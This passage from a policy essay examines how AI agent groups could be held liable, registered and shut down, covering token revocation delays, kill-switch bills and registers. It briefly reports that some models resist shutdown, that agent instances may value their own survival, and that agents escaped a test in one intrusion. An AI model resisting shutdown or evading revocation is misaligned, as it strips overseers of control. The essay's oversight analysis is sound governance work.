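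These replies depend on voters staying in control. LoPucki points out that American companies have rights to free speech and to spend money on political campaigns, and that an algorithm in charge of a company could exercise them. An A-corp with a lot to lose from a new tax would have the means and the motive to oppose it. Legislators could deny A-corps political rights in the law that creates them, which would be easier than doing so after A-corps had become rich, though courts might strike down the restriction.

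Human ownership preserves some human control, because an owner can take the profits or close the business. That control weakens if owners let AI managers use part of the assets for the managers' own goals. Arbel and colleagues want that arrangement so that agents have something to lose, but it would mean that a growing share of the money serves purposes no human chose.

### Keeping the humans responsible

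For the supplier, the most important objection is that an entity with little money can take the blame for people who have plenty. The retailer can say that the A-corp's manager issued the token, and the developer can say that the A-corp was an independent company using a licensed model. A court then rules against the A-corp, which pays $20,000 and closes. The retailer has saved the wages of a purchasing department, and the developer keeps its licence fee. Kanojia calls this a "liability sink". Leibo and colleagues, who favour personhood in some cases, also say it is hazardous for an owner to take the benefits of an AI while outsiders bear the risk.

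Arbel and colleagues reply that anyone who ordered the harm, or who carelessly built the AI that caused it, would be liable whether or not an A-corp was involved. But the supplier would have to prove that fault, and the retailer's lawyers could quote the argument for A-corps, which rests on the claim that humans often can't foresee or control what their agents do.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) would keep responsibility with humans. The paper covers AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people through gig-work websites, who may not know what they are helping with. Krook considers four possible defendants in each of five situations: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker. Of the twenty results, Krook finds clear guilt in only one. Ten depend on what the person knew or intended, and in nine nobody is liable. This count overstates the gap in liability, because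 the nine include results for the AI agent itself, which no court can convict today. The gap is real for users who can't be identified and for long chains of agents, where no human may have known about the crime.

Krook doubts that punishing the AI would fill the gap. If a court bans one instance, the user can open another. Punishing the model would affect every other customer's instances, which have done nothing wrong, and an agent that loses its ID can get a new one. An A-corp would work better, since a fine could bankrupt the whole group at once, but Krook thinks it still leaves "some holes" and wants users to be liable as well. Krook draws partly on the English law on dangerous animals. The keeper of a tiger pays for the harm it does, however strong the cage was. For a dog, the keeper's liability depends largely on whether the keeper knew that it was dangerous. A similar rule would make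 the retailer pay if it ran agents of a kind known to overwrite records, but would help less the first time a model did something new.

An agent group could still have a legal identity if its owner had to pay whatever the A-corp could not. The certificates, the disclosed owner and the ban on blaming a subagent would all work just as well. Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal for accident victims would make the owner liable without piercing the corporate veil. As the only shareholder, the retailer would owe the remaining $1.98 million.

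Making owners pay in full seems the better design wherever a solvent owner exists. A separate fund or entity adds most when the owner is poor, dead or impossible to find, and even then it helps only if somebody has already set aside enough money. But an owner who got no protection from forming an A-corp would have little reason to form one, which is the problem Arbel and colleagues wanted to avoid. A government that wanted every agent group to have a named owner would therefore probably have to make registration compulsory.

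## Who would keep a register of agents, and what would make anyone join it?

The token chain in the retailer example ends at a root key, and a login provider vouches for the key's owner. This works as long as the provider is trustworthy and the retailer keeps the same key. A public register would be more durable. Like a register of companies, it could show who owns an agent group, which keys can currently sign for it, what it may do, and whether it is in good standing, meaning its owner has kept the entry up to date and nobody has suspended it. The supplier could look up the group before accepting its first order, and a court could still look it up years later, after the retailer had changed its name and replaced its keys.

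### Two designs

Arbel and colleagues would build their A-corp register on the company registers that American states already run. Before a bank lends to an LLC, it checks the state's register, then contacts the managers to confirm that the applicant may borrow. An AI manager can't sign papers in front of a notary, so an A-corp's entry would include its public keys. The purchasing agent would sign its order, and the supplier's software would check the signature against the register, probably within 300 milliseconds.

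The register could also publish limits for each key, such as commitments of up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. An order outside those limits would fail automatically, like a card payment above the cardholder's credit limit. But published limits would help sellers bargain. A saucepan supplier that can see the copy's $50,000 limit knows how much the retailer is prepared to spend.

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues proposed in November 2026, would keep such terms private. Each agent would enter the register as a "legal object" tied to a legal person who answers for it. Its first record, like a birth certificate, would show who created it and on what authority. Anyone could search for an agent, but not for an owner's name, which the registrar would hold. The public record would cover registration and changes in ownership or legal status. The agent's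 instructions, contracts and detailed history would stay in a private system.

The register would still show that a set of instructions existed on a certain date, so a retailer couldn't quietly rewrite them after an accident. Blycha and colleagues suggest cryptography might later let an agent prove an order is within its limit without revealing the limit. The saucepan supplier would then lose its bargaining advantage.

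The two designs differ most in how they treat agents that other agents create. An A-corp's manager could give narrow permissions to any number of copies, because the A-corp would answer for all of them. Under the other scheme, every copy or subagent would need its own entry, listed beneath its creator's, before it did anything. The retailer would decide in advance how many the purchasing agent could create, how many generations there could be, and which models and hosts they could use. Control software would check each new copy against that policy and would not pass on messages from a copy without an entry.

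An agent's entry would stay on the register after the agent stopped running. The subagent that overwrote the supplier's records, for example, would still be listed under the saucepan copy that started it.

Copies can also overwhelm the people supervising them, because each one may ask a human to approve a doubtful decision. Blycha and colleagues would cap the whole group's requests and suspend further copying if the group exceeded the cap. They would also bar an agent from approving requests from agents it had created.

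### What needs an entry

A legislature could make the retailer register only the group, the group and its lasting agents, or every instance. Under any of these rules, the three outside firms would register their own agents, which leaves fourteen agents for the retailer. Suppose a lasting agent is one that keeps its own memory or keys after a job ends, so that only the purchasing agent qualifies. Suppose the retailer places one such order on each of 250 working days.

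| What the retailer must register | Permanent entries | New entries per order | New entries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The group and each lasting agent | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The group and every instance | 2 | 13 | 3,250 |

If 100,000 retailers did the same, registering every instance would create 1.3 million entries a day. With 100 helpers per order, the maximum that Kimi K2.5's developer advertises, the total would be 10 million a day. Computers could handle that volume, since Let's Encrypt was issuing about ten million website certificates on a busy day by late 2025. Looking up entries would be manageable too, since Arbel and colleagues cite more than 4 billion checks a day on Let's Encrypt's certificates.

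Checking who is behind each entry would be harder. Let's Encrypt is fast and free because it confirms only that an applicant controls a website, not who the applicant is. If checking each of the retailer's new entries cost $50, the total would be $162,500 a year, about four times the $40,000 of expected harm in the earlier example. The registrar would therefore have to check the retailer once and let its copies inherit the result.

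Entries for individual copies would then not help establish who pays. They would help show which agent acted, but the supplier can often learn that from the tokens in its own log. Their main advantage is that an independent registrar holds them, so they survive if the retailer loses its records. That may justify the trouble for agents that run a power grid or move large sums of money. For a kitchenware retailer, it seems enough to register the group and its lasting agents, and to require the retailer to keep delegation records for its other agents.

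### What company registers have achieved

When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators struggled to tell who had dealt with which of its many subsidiaries. Governments responded by creating the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for companies and other organisations that take part in financial transactions. A global foundation oversees the system, and competing issuers charge roughly $50 to $100 a year for a code. Since 2017 the system has also collected the names of each company's direct and ultimate parents, meaning the companies that include it in their consolidated accounts.

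The parent records have gaps because a company can leave out its parent if it gives an accepted reason, such as that a private individual owns it or that local law forbids disclosure. Companies must renew their entries every year, and many let them lapse. About three million codes exist worldwide, so only a small fraction of companies have one.

Companies registered for Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs) in large numbers when they couldn't trade without one. EU rules that took effect in January 2018 barred investment firms from trading for a corporate client that lacked an LEI. The number of LEIs roughly doubled during 2017, as companies prepared for the change.

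Beneficial-ownership registers list the people who ultimately own or control a company. Britain has had a public one since 2016, but for years the registrar accepted almost anything companies filed. The campaign group Global Witness found in 2018 that about 4,000 of the listed owners were under two years old. Compulsory identity checks began only in November 2025. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to member states' registers because it intruded too far on owners' privacy.

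The United States began collecting ownership reports in January 2024 under the Corporate Transparency Act. The Treasury expected the duty to apply to about 32.6 million companies, and estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report. It put the total first-year cost at about $22.7 billion. In March 2025, after a series of court challenges, the Treasury rewrote the reporting rule, without a vote in Congress, to exempt every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. The exemption was still in force in early 2026.

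An agent register would have the same gap. If an American LLC owned the purchasing agent, the register could name the LLC, but the supplier might have no way to find out who owned the LLC. This would matter much more if the LLC had only $10,000 than if it were rich.

Investment firms also helped enforce the LEI, because they had to turn away clients without a code. The American register had no equivalent. A company that ignored its reporting duty risked a penalty, but its customers had no reason to ask whether it had filed.

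### Why some owners would stay away

Some owners would join a register voluntarily, because suppliers that ship goods on credit want to know who will pay, and owners with good records want customers to see them. Kevin Werbach proposes adding legal rewards, according to Blycha and colleagues. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier. Standard registration would record what the agent does, who deploys it, what data it can use and how autonomous it is, and would give the deployer some legal protection in return. Full registration would add a bond and an agreed way of settling disputes. The protection would have to be valuable to attract anyone, but if it limits what the deployer owes, victims bear the rest of the loss unless the bond covers it.

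Arbel and colleagues think market pressure won't be enough because many victims never choose to deal with an agent. A pedestrian, for example, can't check an AI-driven car's registration before it hits them. Some agents will present false credentials, and buyers of illegal goods may prefer a seller that nobody can trace. Many honest businesses would also rather not check, because checks cost money and may drive away customers, and a business that never looked is harder to blame. The saucepan supplier might easily choose not to check, since it wants the order whoever places it.

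Under the A-corp proposal, agents taking economically significant actions would therefore have to belong to a registered A-corp and show its credentials, which businesses would have to check. A business that failed to check could share liability for any resulting harm. Unregistered agents would lose access to banks and payment systems, and anyone who presented a forged credential could face civil or criminal penalties. The law could start with finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving.

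Blycha and colleagues also want registration to be a condition of doing business, as it is for companies and ships. Agents would have to register before they first act, because if one registers later, there is no record of who authorised its earlier actions. The owner's contracts could also make the owner liable for anything an unregistered copy did, so the retailer would gain nothing by leaving the subagent off the register.

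The two-sided duty looks more promising than a duty on owners alone, given what happened with the LEI. But it depends on whether businesses can recognise an agent. Arbel and colleagues say people buying for themselves would face no new checks. An unregistered agent could pose as one of those people, though, so a shop that wanted to be sure might have to ask every customer to prove they are human.

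### Who would run it

Arbel and colleagues think American states could extend their existing company registers. They see arguments for a single federal register but don't pursue the idea, because it would mean wider changes to how companies form. Countries could recognise each other's entries, as they already do for companies. Blycha and colleagues would let a government either run the register or accredit an independent body to do it. Either way, the registrar would have to be independent of every company that makes or deploys agents, and would owe duties to a court or regulator.

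Their scheme would still depend on a private company for some time. Nooriam, which developed the scheme's protocols, currently maintains the specification and would control testing and certification. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could eventually take over. The IETF did this with the encryption protocol that Netscape created for the early web.

Companies that manage internet domain names have put forward their own plans, according to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*. Verisign wants two new types of domain record, one holding an agent's connection details and cryptographic data and one listing where to find such records. Identity Digital, which says it runs more than 34 million domains, proposes giving each agent a lasting identity linked to a responsible party. Investigators could follow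 that identity even after the agent's keys or the domain's owner had changed. A third project, Groundmark, has no central registrar. An identity service would confirm who operates an agent and have to disclose how it checked. In July 2026, the IETF held a session on how to find agents, but the session had not yet led to a working group.

Domain names are a convenient starting point because most businesses already have one. But anyone can buy a domain for a few dollars, so the supplier couldn't tell from a domain record alone whether its owner could pay $2 million. The domain companies could also earn money by selling names for agents, so they have a reason to favour registering every agent over registering groups.

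### What governments require now

Current rules mostly cover particular AI systems or users. Broader registration of agents exists so far only in proposals and technical standards.

| Place | What goes on record | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | High-risk AI systems and their providers | Enacted |
| China | Generative AI services for the public | In force |
| China | Identity codes for agents | National standard |
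| New South Wales | Each use of AI by a state agency | In force |
| Singapore | Agents that public agencies deploy | Internal register under development |
| Singapore | Agents generally | Government still assessing the need |
| Estonia | Identity codes for agents | Planned |
| Vietnam | Electronic identities for software, linked to owners | Draft law |
| Wyoming | Companies that software governs | In force |

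The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to register themselves and the system before putting it on the market. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027. Blycha and colleagues expect most agents to fall outside these high-risk categories, and the retailer's purchasing agent probably would too. Even a provider that must register does so once for each system, not for each running instance.

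China's market regulator published a national standard for connecting AI agents in June 2026. It aims to create one identity system for all agents, Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, and one of its seven parts covers identity codes. The standard covers steps from registration and the issue of credentials to an agent's use of outside services, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа*. Cao calls it a guideline, and many Chinese national standards are voluntary. But China already requires many providers of public chatbots to register with its internet regulator before launch.

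In November 2026, the Singaporean member of parliament Tin Pei Ling proposed a register that would let others verify an agent's identity and authority. AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports that the minister Jasmin Lau supported the aim but did not commit to a national register. Lau told parliament that agents can act for people but cannot answer for them. Singapore's financial regulator is developing a system to check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. Another agency is working with companies including Google and Cloudflare to test domain names as a way to identify agents. The government is also building an internal register of public-sector agents and the officers responsible for them.

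Estonia announced in June 2026 that it would give agents their own ID numbers, so that people could use an agent without handing over their entire digital identity (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). A government spokesman said much work remained before the first code could be issued (ABC Color, 2026, *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial*). The Estonian digital policy specialist Luukas Ilves writes in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that the plan only extends the country's existing system of identity and delegated authority to agents, contrary to headlines suggesting that it gave bots legal rights. Extending an existing system would cost less than starting again, but few countries have a digital identity system as widely used as Estonia's.

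New South Wales registers uses of AI rather than individual agents. Since July 2026 its agencies have had to record each use, appoint an accountable official and reassess a use when its function or risk changes. A purchasing department would have one entry however many copies of an agent it ran. Blycha and colleagues also describe Vietnam's draft law, which went before the National Assembly in October 2026 and would allow the electronic identity of a piece of software to be linked to its owner or lawful manager.

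The US state laws closest to an A-corp register apply to companies. Wyoming's law on decentralised autonomous organisations requires their founding documents to include a public identifier for any blockchain program that runs them, which is a small precedent for listing software keys on a company register. California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not create a register of agents.

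### The case against a compulsory register

Compulsory registration burdens small users more than large ones, relative to what they stand to gain. A retailer can pay someone to maintain its entry, but a student whose agent sells second-hand books may give up. If every business had to check the same register before accepting an order, a failure at the registrar could also stop trade across the country. Exempting small transactions would help the student, and keeping copies of the register in several places would reduce the risk of a shutdown.

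Surveillance is a harder problem because the registrar, like a login provider, could learn whom an agent deals with when businesses check the agent's entry. Let's Encrypt closed its service for live certificate checks in August 2025, mainly because a query could reveal which website someone was visiting. It now publishes lists of cancelled certificates that browsers can download. A registrar could let businesses download the whole list of keys, though their copies would sometimes be out of date.

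The identities would still be stored in one place. Members of the UK Parliament who oppose a national digital ID for people have objected that it would centralise sensitive information and allow "unprecedented levels of state monitoring". An agent register would be most like a national ID if it covered private individuals as well as businesses.

Critics can also argue that the register would burden people who obey the law while missing the most dangerous agents. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free and run it on their own computer without telling a registrar. Blycha and colleagues accept that registration cannot prevent this, and aim to limit the money, data and computing power that unregistered agents can get from others.

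The most serious political objection to a register is that a government that decides which agents may trade could decide who may use software at all. It could refuse to register a newspaper's research agent, or suspend an opposition party's agents before an election. American courts might resist such a broad rule, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A duty to register that applied only when an agent spent money or entered someone else's system would be easier to defend than one that applied before running a model at home. Legislators could also require the registrar to accept anyone who proved their identity and met published conditions, and let a court review any refusal or suspension.

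## Who may shut down an agent's copies and subagents, and how would the order reach them?

If a registrar suspended the retailer's entry, suppliers would turn the retailer's agents away, but the agents would keep running. The cloud company could end them in seconds, but its contract may not let it do so in response to a stranger's complaint. The retailer could end them at any time but may have no duty to. Stopping a group of agents therefore depends on who has the right to order it, who has the technical means, and whether anyone has a duty to act.

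OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), an early paper on these questions by Yonadav Shavit and colleagues, suggests requiring deployers to ensure that a user can always stop an agent, either by withdrawing one kind of access, such as payment credentials, or by shutting it down. The user should also be able to stop every subagent the agent has started, and the agent should not be able to interfere. Because some users will be unable or unwilling to act, Shavit and colleagues want the deployer and the owner of the computers running the agent to serve as backups. Engineers call this interruptibility, and it is now a common principle. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes it in a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

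### Who can stop what

| Who | Source of the right | What they can stop | What they can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Employer's permission, or a contract with the agent's vendor | Whatever the software's stop button covers | Copies that the software doesn't track |
| Deployer | It granted the agents their authority | Its own agents and their tokens | Outside firms' agents |
| Developer | Licence terms | Access to a model that it runs for customers | Weights that customers already hold |
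| Host | Rental contract | Every process on its computers | Agents on other companies' computers |
| Registrar | Registration law | Dealings with businesses that check the register | The processes themselves |
| Court or regulator | A lawsuit or a statute | Whatever the companies it can give orders to are able to stop | Agents run by companies beyond its jurisdiction |

Alex Goryachev, who writes about AI governance, points out that a business building on a vendor's model can shut down only its own use of it, so it should settle the vendor's responsibilities before signing a contract.

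If these parties disagree, agency law settles some of the disputes. A principal can withdraw a legal agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, though it may owe damages for breaking the promise. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the retailer could stop the order even if the buyer or a software vendor wanted it to continue.

The harder case is when the host wants to stop the agents and the retailer doesn't. A sensible rule would let anyone with a right to stop agents pause the ones they control, but require the deployer's agreement to restart them. Similarly, in many factories any worker can press the emergency stop, but only a supervisor can restart the line. If the pause went on for too long, a court or regulator would settle the dispute. The rule would need an exception for agents whose sudden absence could hurt someone, such as those helping to run a hospital.

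### Four ways to stop the kitchenware order

Suppose the retailer uses delegation tokens but has allowed its agents to correct suppliers' stock records. The supplier notices the subagent's changes and phones the retailer while all seventeen agents are running. The retailer's fourteen agents run on one cloud company's computers, and the three outside agents run elsewhere. The table shows the effects of four increasingly drastic steps the people involved could take.

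| Step | Agents still running | What those agents can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer ends the purchasing agent's process | 16: the twelve copies, the subagent and the three outside agents | Everything their tokens allow |
| Retailer cancels the purchasing agent's token | The same 16 | The copies and the subagent can compute, but suppliers that know of the cancellation refuse their requests. The outside agents keep their own firms' credentials |
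| Host cuts off the retailer's computing power | 3: the outside agents | Finish work they have already accepted |
| Bank freezes the retailer's account | The same 3 | Finish that work, but without payment from the account |

Shutting down the purchasing agent does not by itself stop its copies, because each one is a separate process. Unless the software shuts them down too, they keep running without their orchestrator, and the retailer has to find them one by one.

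Cancelling the purchasing agent's token works better. Every token below it depends on it, so the twelve copies' tokens and the subagent's all fail, even if the retailer has no list of the copies. But the agents can still use data they have already downloaded or any password they have found.

Cutting off computing power doesn't require an agent's cooperation, which matters because tests have found that some models resist being shut down. Blycha and colleagues describe a hardware design from the chip maker NVIDIA, which NVIDIA says can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted area. Ending a process can erase its working memory, so the host should save a copy of that memory first.

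Freezing the account stops the agents from buying more computing time or paying for outside help. It also stops the retailer from paying its staff, unless the agents have their own account.

In this case, the retailer could skip all of these steps and cancel only the saucepan copy's token. That would also disable the subagent's token and leave the other eleven copies working. The retailer would have to know which copy is responsible, so the tracing records are useful during an accident as well as afterwards.

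### The minutes before a cancellation takes effect

A supplier can refuse a cancelled token only if it knows about the cancellation. *OpenAgenet* (2026) proposes a design for a network of agents in which the news may pass through a governance record, a central status service, an index and each participant's stored copy. The paper recommends that every check report where the status came from and how recent it is. If the supplier updates its list every five minutes and the subagent makes ten changes a second, the subagent could make 3,000 more changes after the retailer cancels its token.

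Even in a fast system, agents can keep acting until a cancellation reaches them. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated an attack on a payment agent in a delegation chain three levels deep. Under the fastest method it compared, which sent out cancellations immediately, agents still carried out about 15 operations after the cancellation. That is roughly the number to expect from the simulation's settings, because a message took ten steps to arrive, and three agents that each act in half of those steps would carry out 15 operations.

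Short-lived tokens limit the damage when the cancellation never reaches a supplier. The subagent's token expires after ten minutes, so the supplier will still refuse it after that. The purchasing agent's token lasts eight hours, so the supplier might accept it all day.

Another approach makes tokens expire unless the agent above keeps proving that it is active. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes one such existing scheme, called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials. If the retailer's copies needed a new proof every 30 seconds, shutting down the purchasing agent would disable all of them within about half a minute. A crash or a lost internet connection would also disable them, so the method is risky for work that shouldn't stop suddenly.

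The delay also affects who pays. If the saucepan copy orders $30,000 of pans two minutes after the cancellation, from a supplier that hasn't heard about it, the retailer will probably have to pay. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English husband had led a trader to believe that his wife could buy goods on his behalf. He later became insane, which ended her authority, but the trader didn't know and kept supplying her. The husband still owed the money. Blycha and colleagues suggest that businesses agree by contract to treat a recorded cancellation as notice. They accept that binding anyone outside the contract would require legislation.

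### Work that is already under way

Suppose the subagent had asked the supplier's system to replace the whole stock list at midnight. The system checks the token only when it accepts the job, so it would still replace the list at midnight, hours after the subagent's process ended.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that the usual signs of a successful shutdown can mislead, because another company's system may still hold a job it has accepted after the task is cancelled, its process has ended and its token is invalid. They propose first stopping anyone from issuing new authority under the old grant. Every outside service would then recheck authority at the moment an action takes effect, and the companies would account for any messages still in transit.

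In their small tests, which used no real outside services, the late action went through in all three runs that lacked the second check. The system rejected it in both runs that combined the check with a block on new authority. The method can't reverse an action that has already taken effect, and it can't cover a service that reveals nothing about its pending jobs. For such a service, the result is "indeterminate", however long the retailer waits. The retailer shouldn't tell the supplier that everything has stopped just because nothing has happened for ten minutes.

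The freight agent may also be working for fifty other customers, and shutting it down would leave their goods in warehouses. *VERA* (2026), a design for cancelling permissions across companies, aims to remove one customer's authority while preserving the others'. Zhu and Wang add that the agent mustn't finish the retailer's job under another customer's permission. If it has separate authority to continue, it should switch to that authority explicitly and leave a record.

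Stopping an agent before it finishes a task can also cause losses. A copy may have half finished a customs declaration, or booked a lorry but not ordered the pans to fill it. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that stops after sending two of five invitations to a meeting. They suggest that an agent prepare a fallback before it starts, such as a script that tells the two guests the meeting may not happen.

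A fallback may need permissions that the shutdown has just removed. If the retailer cancels every token, the fallback can't cancel the lorry. The retailer could give a simple program a separate token that only lets it withdraw unpaid orders and notify suppliers. This program should be ordinary software if possible, because another AI agent could have the same fault as the ones it is cleaning up after.

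A suspended token can work again once the retailer has checked the agent, but after revocation the retailer must decide whether to issue a new one. Suspension is better when nobody yet knows what has gone wrong.

### Ending an agent's authority or dissolving its company

Blycha and colleagues treat shutting down an agent as a legal act as well as a technical one. Their "legal kill switch" ends the agent's authority under agreed conditions, such as a breach of contract, an instruction from the person responsible for the agent, or an unregistered copy. The cancellation passes to every subagent whose credentials derive from the agent's. Contracts can give the owner time to fix a problem first, or narrow the agent's powers if ending them would be too costly. The system would record when the authority ended and when the agent actually stopped, so a court could see who was responsible for the agent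 in between.

The kill switch works by cancelling credentials, so it can't stop an unregistered copy, which has none, or an agent that can damage a system without presenting its credential. Someone still has to end those agents' processes.

Arbel and colleagues would shut down the whole A-corp by dissolving it. If only one instance ends, the A-corp keeps its property, contracts and reputation, and its manager can start another instance. Dissolution gives courts a precise test of shutdown, since the law determines whether a company exists. But dissolving the company doesn't stop a running process, and Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instances may also care about their own survival.

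When an English court orders a company to be wound up, a liquidator takes over from the directors, sells the assets, pays creditors as far as possible and only then has the company dissolved. If a court dissolved an A-corp before these steps, the supplier would have nobody to sue. The computers should therefore be shut down first, and the A-corp dissolved only after the liquidator has paid what it can to creditors.

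Once someone has asked a court to wind up a company, any transfer of the company's property is void unless the court approves it. A similar rule would let the retailer undo orders that its copies placed after the cancellation. Undoing an order would be unfair to a supplier that had shipped the pans in good faith, so a court would need the same power to approve ordinary sales.

Winding up a parent company doesn't automatically close its subsidiaries. The liquidator takes control of their shares and decides whether to sell the subsidiaries, keep them running or close them. By contrast, cancelling a parent token disables every agent below it at once.

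Receivership, in which a court puts an outsider in charge of a business or some of its assets, may suit a large agent group better. A receiver could take control of the root key, cancel the dangerous agents' tokens and issue new ones to agents doing essential work. But courts usually take hours or days to appoint a receiver, and the receiver would have to understand the group within minutes. Operators of large groups would need to choose someone in advance and give that person the technical means to take over.

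### How regulators close a bank

Banking regulators have the most experience stopping one part of a group without destroying the rest. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, its London subsidiary depended on the New York parent for cash. The bankruptcy cut off that cash, so the subsidiary could no longer pay its debts, and some clients waited years to recover their assets.

Large banks have to prepare plans, sometimes called living wills, for their own failure. Under one approach, called single point of entry, regulators take over only the group's top parent company. Its shareholders and lenders bear the losses, while its subsidiaries stay open. American law also makes certain trading partners wait until the end of the next business day to cancel their contracts, which gives regulators time to move those contracts to a sound company.

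The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed the value of dealing with a subsidiary separately. American regulators closed the parent on a Friday. Over the weekend, the Bank of England arranged the sale of the British subsidiary to HSBC for £1, and the subsidiary's customers could use their accounts on Monday. But authorities don't always use the plans they prepare. That same month, Swiss authorities set aside their plan for Credit Suisse and chose a takeover by UBS.

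This approach is almost the reverse of cancelling a parent token, because bank regulators replace whoever is in charge and keep the useful parts running. The retailer could do the same by shutting down the purchasing agent, suspending any copy that can change records, and giving the others new tokens from a replacement orchestrator. The freight and customs agents could then finish shipments that had already left the warehouse.

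A company whose agents route ambulances or balance an electricity grid should have a shutdown plan, or "living will", before it starts them. The plan should list which agents depend on each other, which must keep running, and who can take over their work. A kitchenware retailer hardly needs one, because stopping all its agents would at worst delay deliveries.

### Shutdown orders from governments

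Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the federal government order AI shutdowns. The bill would apply to companies that offer others access to a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and brought in at least $500 million in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to stop the model running, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down.

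The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident", such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or causing at least $100 million of damage that its developer or operator didn't intend. The company would have to save the model's weights and activity data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Ignoring an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

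The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The Secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as refusal, so a company that asked at the deadline could wait until a week after the order for an answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who orders a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. Lieu's bill does say who would give the order, but its definition of an incident is too broad because it includes an AI system that pursues any goal its developer or operator didn't intend, with no minimum amount of harm. The definition is also too narrow because it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face intrusion began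 in a test, and the government would have to reply that the test ended when the agents escaped.

The bill would do little for the kitchenware supplier. It wouldn't cover the retailer, which doesn't sell access to a model. It might cover the developer, but shutting down the model would affect thousands of other customers. The bill tells the Secretary to consider smaller steps when writing the rules, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving essential services to an older version. Suspending the retailer's account would be more proportionate, although only the retailer could pick out the saucepan copy.

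Existing powers are just as broad. Since August 2026, according to Goryachev, the European Commission has been able to ask developers to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market. In the United States, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. Governments can evidently reach a developer quickly, but they have no comparable way to reach one group of agents among a developer's many customers.

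Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Liability for not pressing the button

A right to stop an agent is of little use to the supplier if nobody uses it. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a deployer or host could bear some of the responsibility for significant ongoing harm that it could have stopped. This goes further than *Vedanta*, under which a parent company isn't liable merely because it could have intervened in its subsidiary's business and didn't.

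The case for a duty is strongest for the retailer. The law rarely requires bystanders to prevent harm, but it more often imposes a duty on someone who created the danger, even innocently. The retailer started the agents and has the best means of stopping them. Once the supplier has phoned, the retailer would struggle to justify letting the subagent run for another hour.

The host didn't create the danger and usually doesn't know what its customers' agents are doing. American copyright law deals with a similar problem by protecting websites from liability for their users' uploads if they promptly remove material after a proper complaint. But websites have often removed lawful material, because ignoring a complaint is riskier for them than obeying it.

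Hosts would have the same incentive. Suppose a host receives a complaint that has a 5% chance of being right. If it is right, waiting will cause $2 million of damage, so the expected harm is $100,000. Ending all the retailer's agents would cost the retailer $200,000, twice the expected harm. The host would end them anyway if it were liable only for failing to stop agents, and would leave them running if it were liable only for stopping them wrongly.

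A half-hour pause that cost the retailer $5,000 would be worthwhile even on such weak evidence, as long as the agents could resume safely. The host should therefore be required to pause the agents and contact the retailer, and should be protected from lawsuits if it does so in good faith. Anyone who knowingly makes a false complaint should pay for the interruption, because otherwise a rival could stop the retailer's agents every December.

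Liability could also discourage companies from acquiring the power to stop agents. A host that can't tell its customers' jobs apart can say that it had no practical way to intervene, much as a parent company can avoid a duty of care by staying out of its subsidiary's safety decisions. Shavit and colleagues think hosts may need to know roughly which agents they are running, but warn that this could threaten users' privacy. For most accidents, it would be enough to require hosts to keep a working contact for each customer and be able to pause that customer's agents separately, without reading what they do.

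Deployers should be less able to use this excuse. If a retailer starts copies that it can't find or stop, a court should treat the missing control as carelessness in itself. Shavit and colleagues would go further and settle in advance how far developers, deployers and users remain accountable after they lose control of an agent, so that all three have a reason to build better controls.

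## How might agents or their owners escape these rules, and what would stop them?

Liability rules, registers and shutdown powers all give somebody a reason to avoid them. An owner who has to pay for accidents its agents cause can save money by becoming hard to sue instead of more careful. Most of the methods are old and courts have answers to them, but those answers date from when forming a company or emptying an account took days and needed human helpers. An AI agent can fill in the forms or move the money in seconds.

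### Splitting a business into many small companies

An owner can put each agent in its own company and keep little money in each one. After *Walkovszky*, that lack of money alone may not be enough for an American court to hold the owner liable.

Registration fees are a modest obstacle. In the earlier example, splitting a company with $100,000 into ten cut the expected liability from $2,000 to $200 a year. Delaware charges an LLC $300 a year, so nine extra companies would cost $2,700 to save $1,800. But the fee doesn't rise with the company's assets, so an owner with $1 million would save $18,000 from the same split and still pay $2,700.

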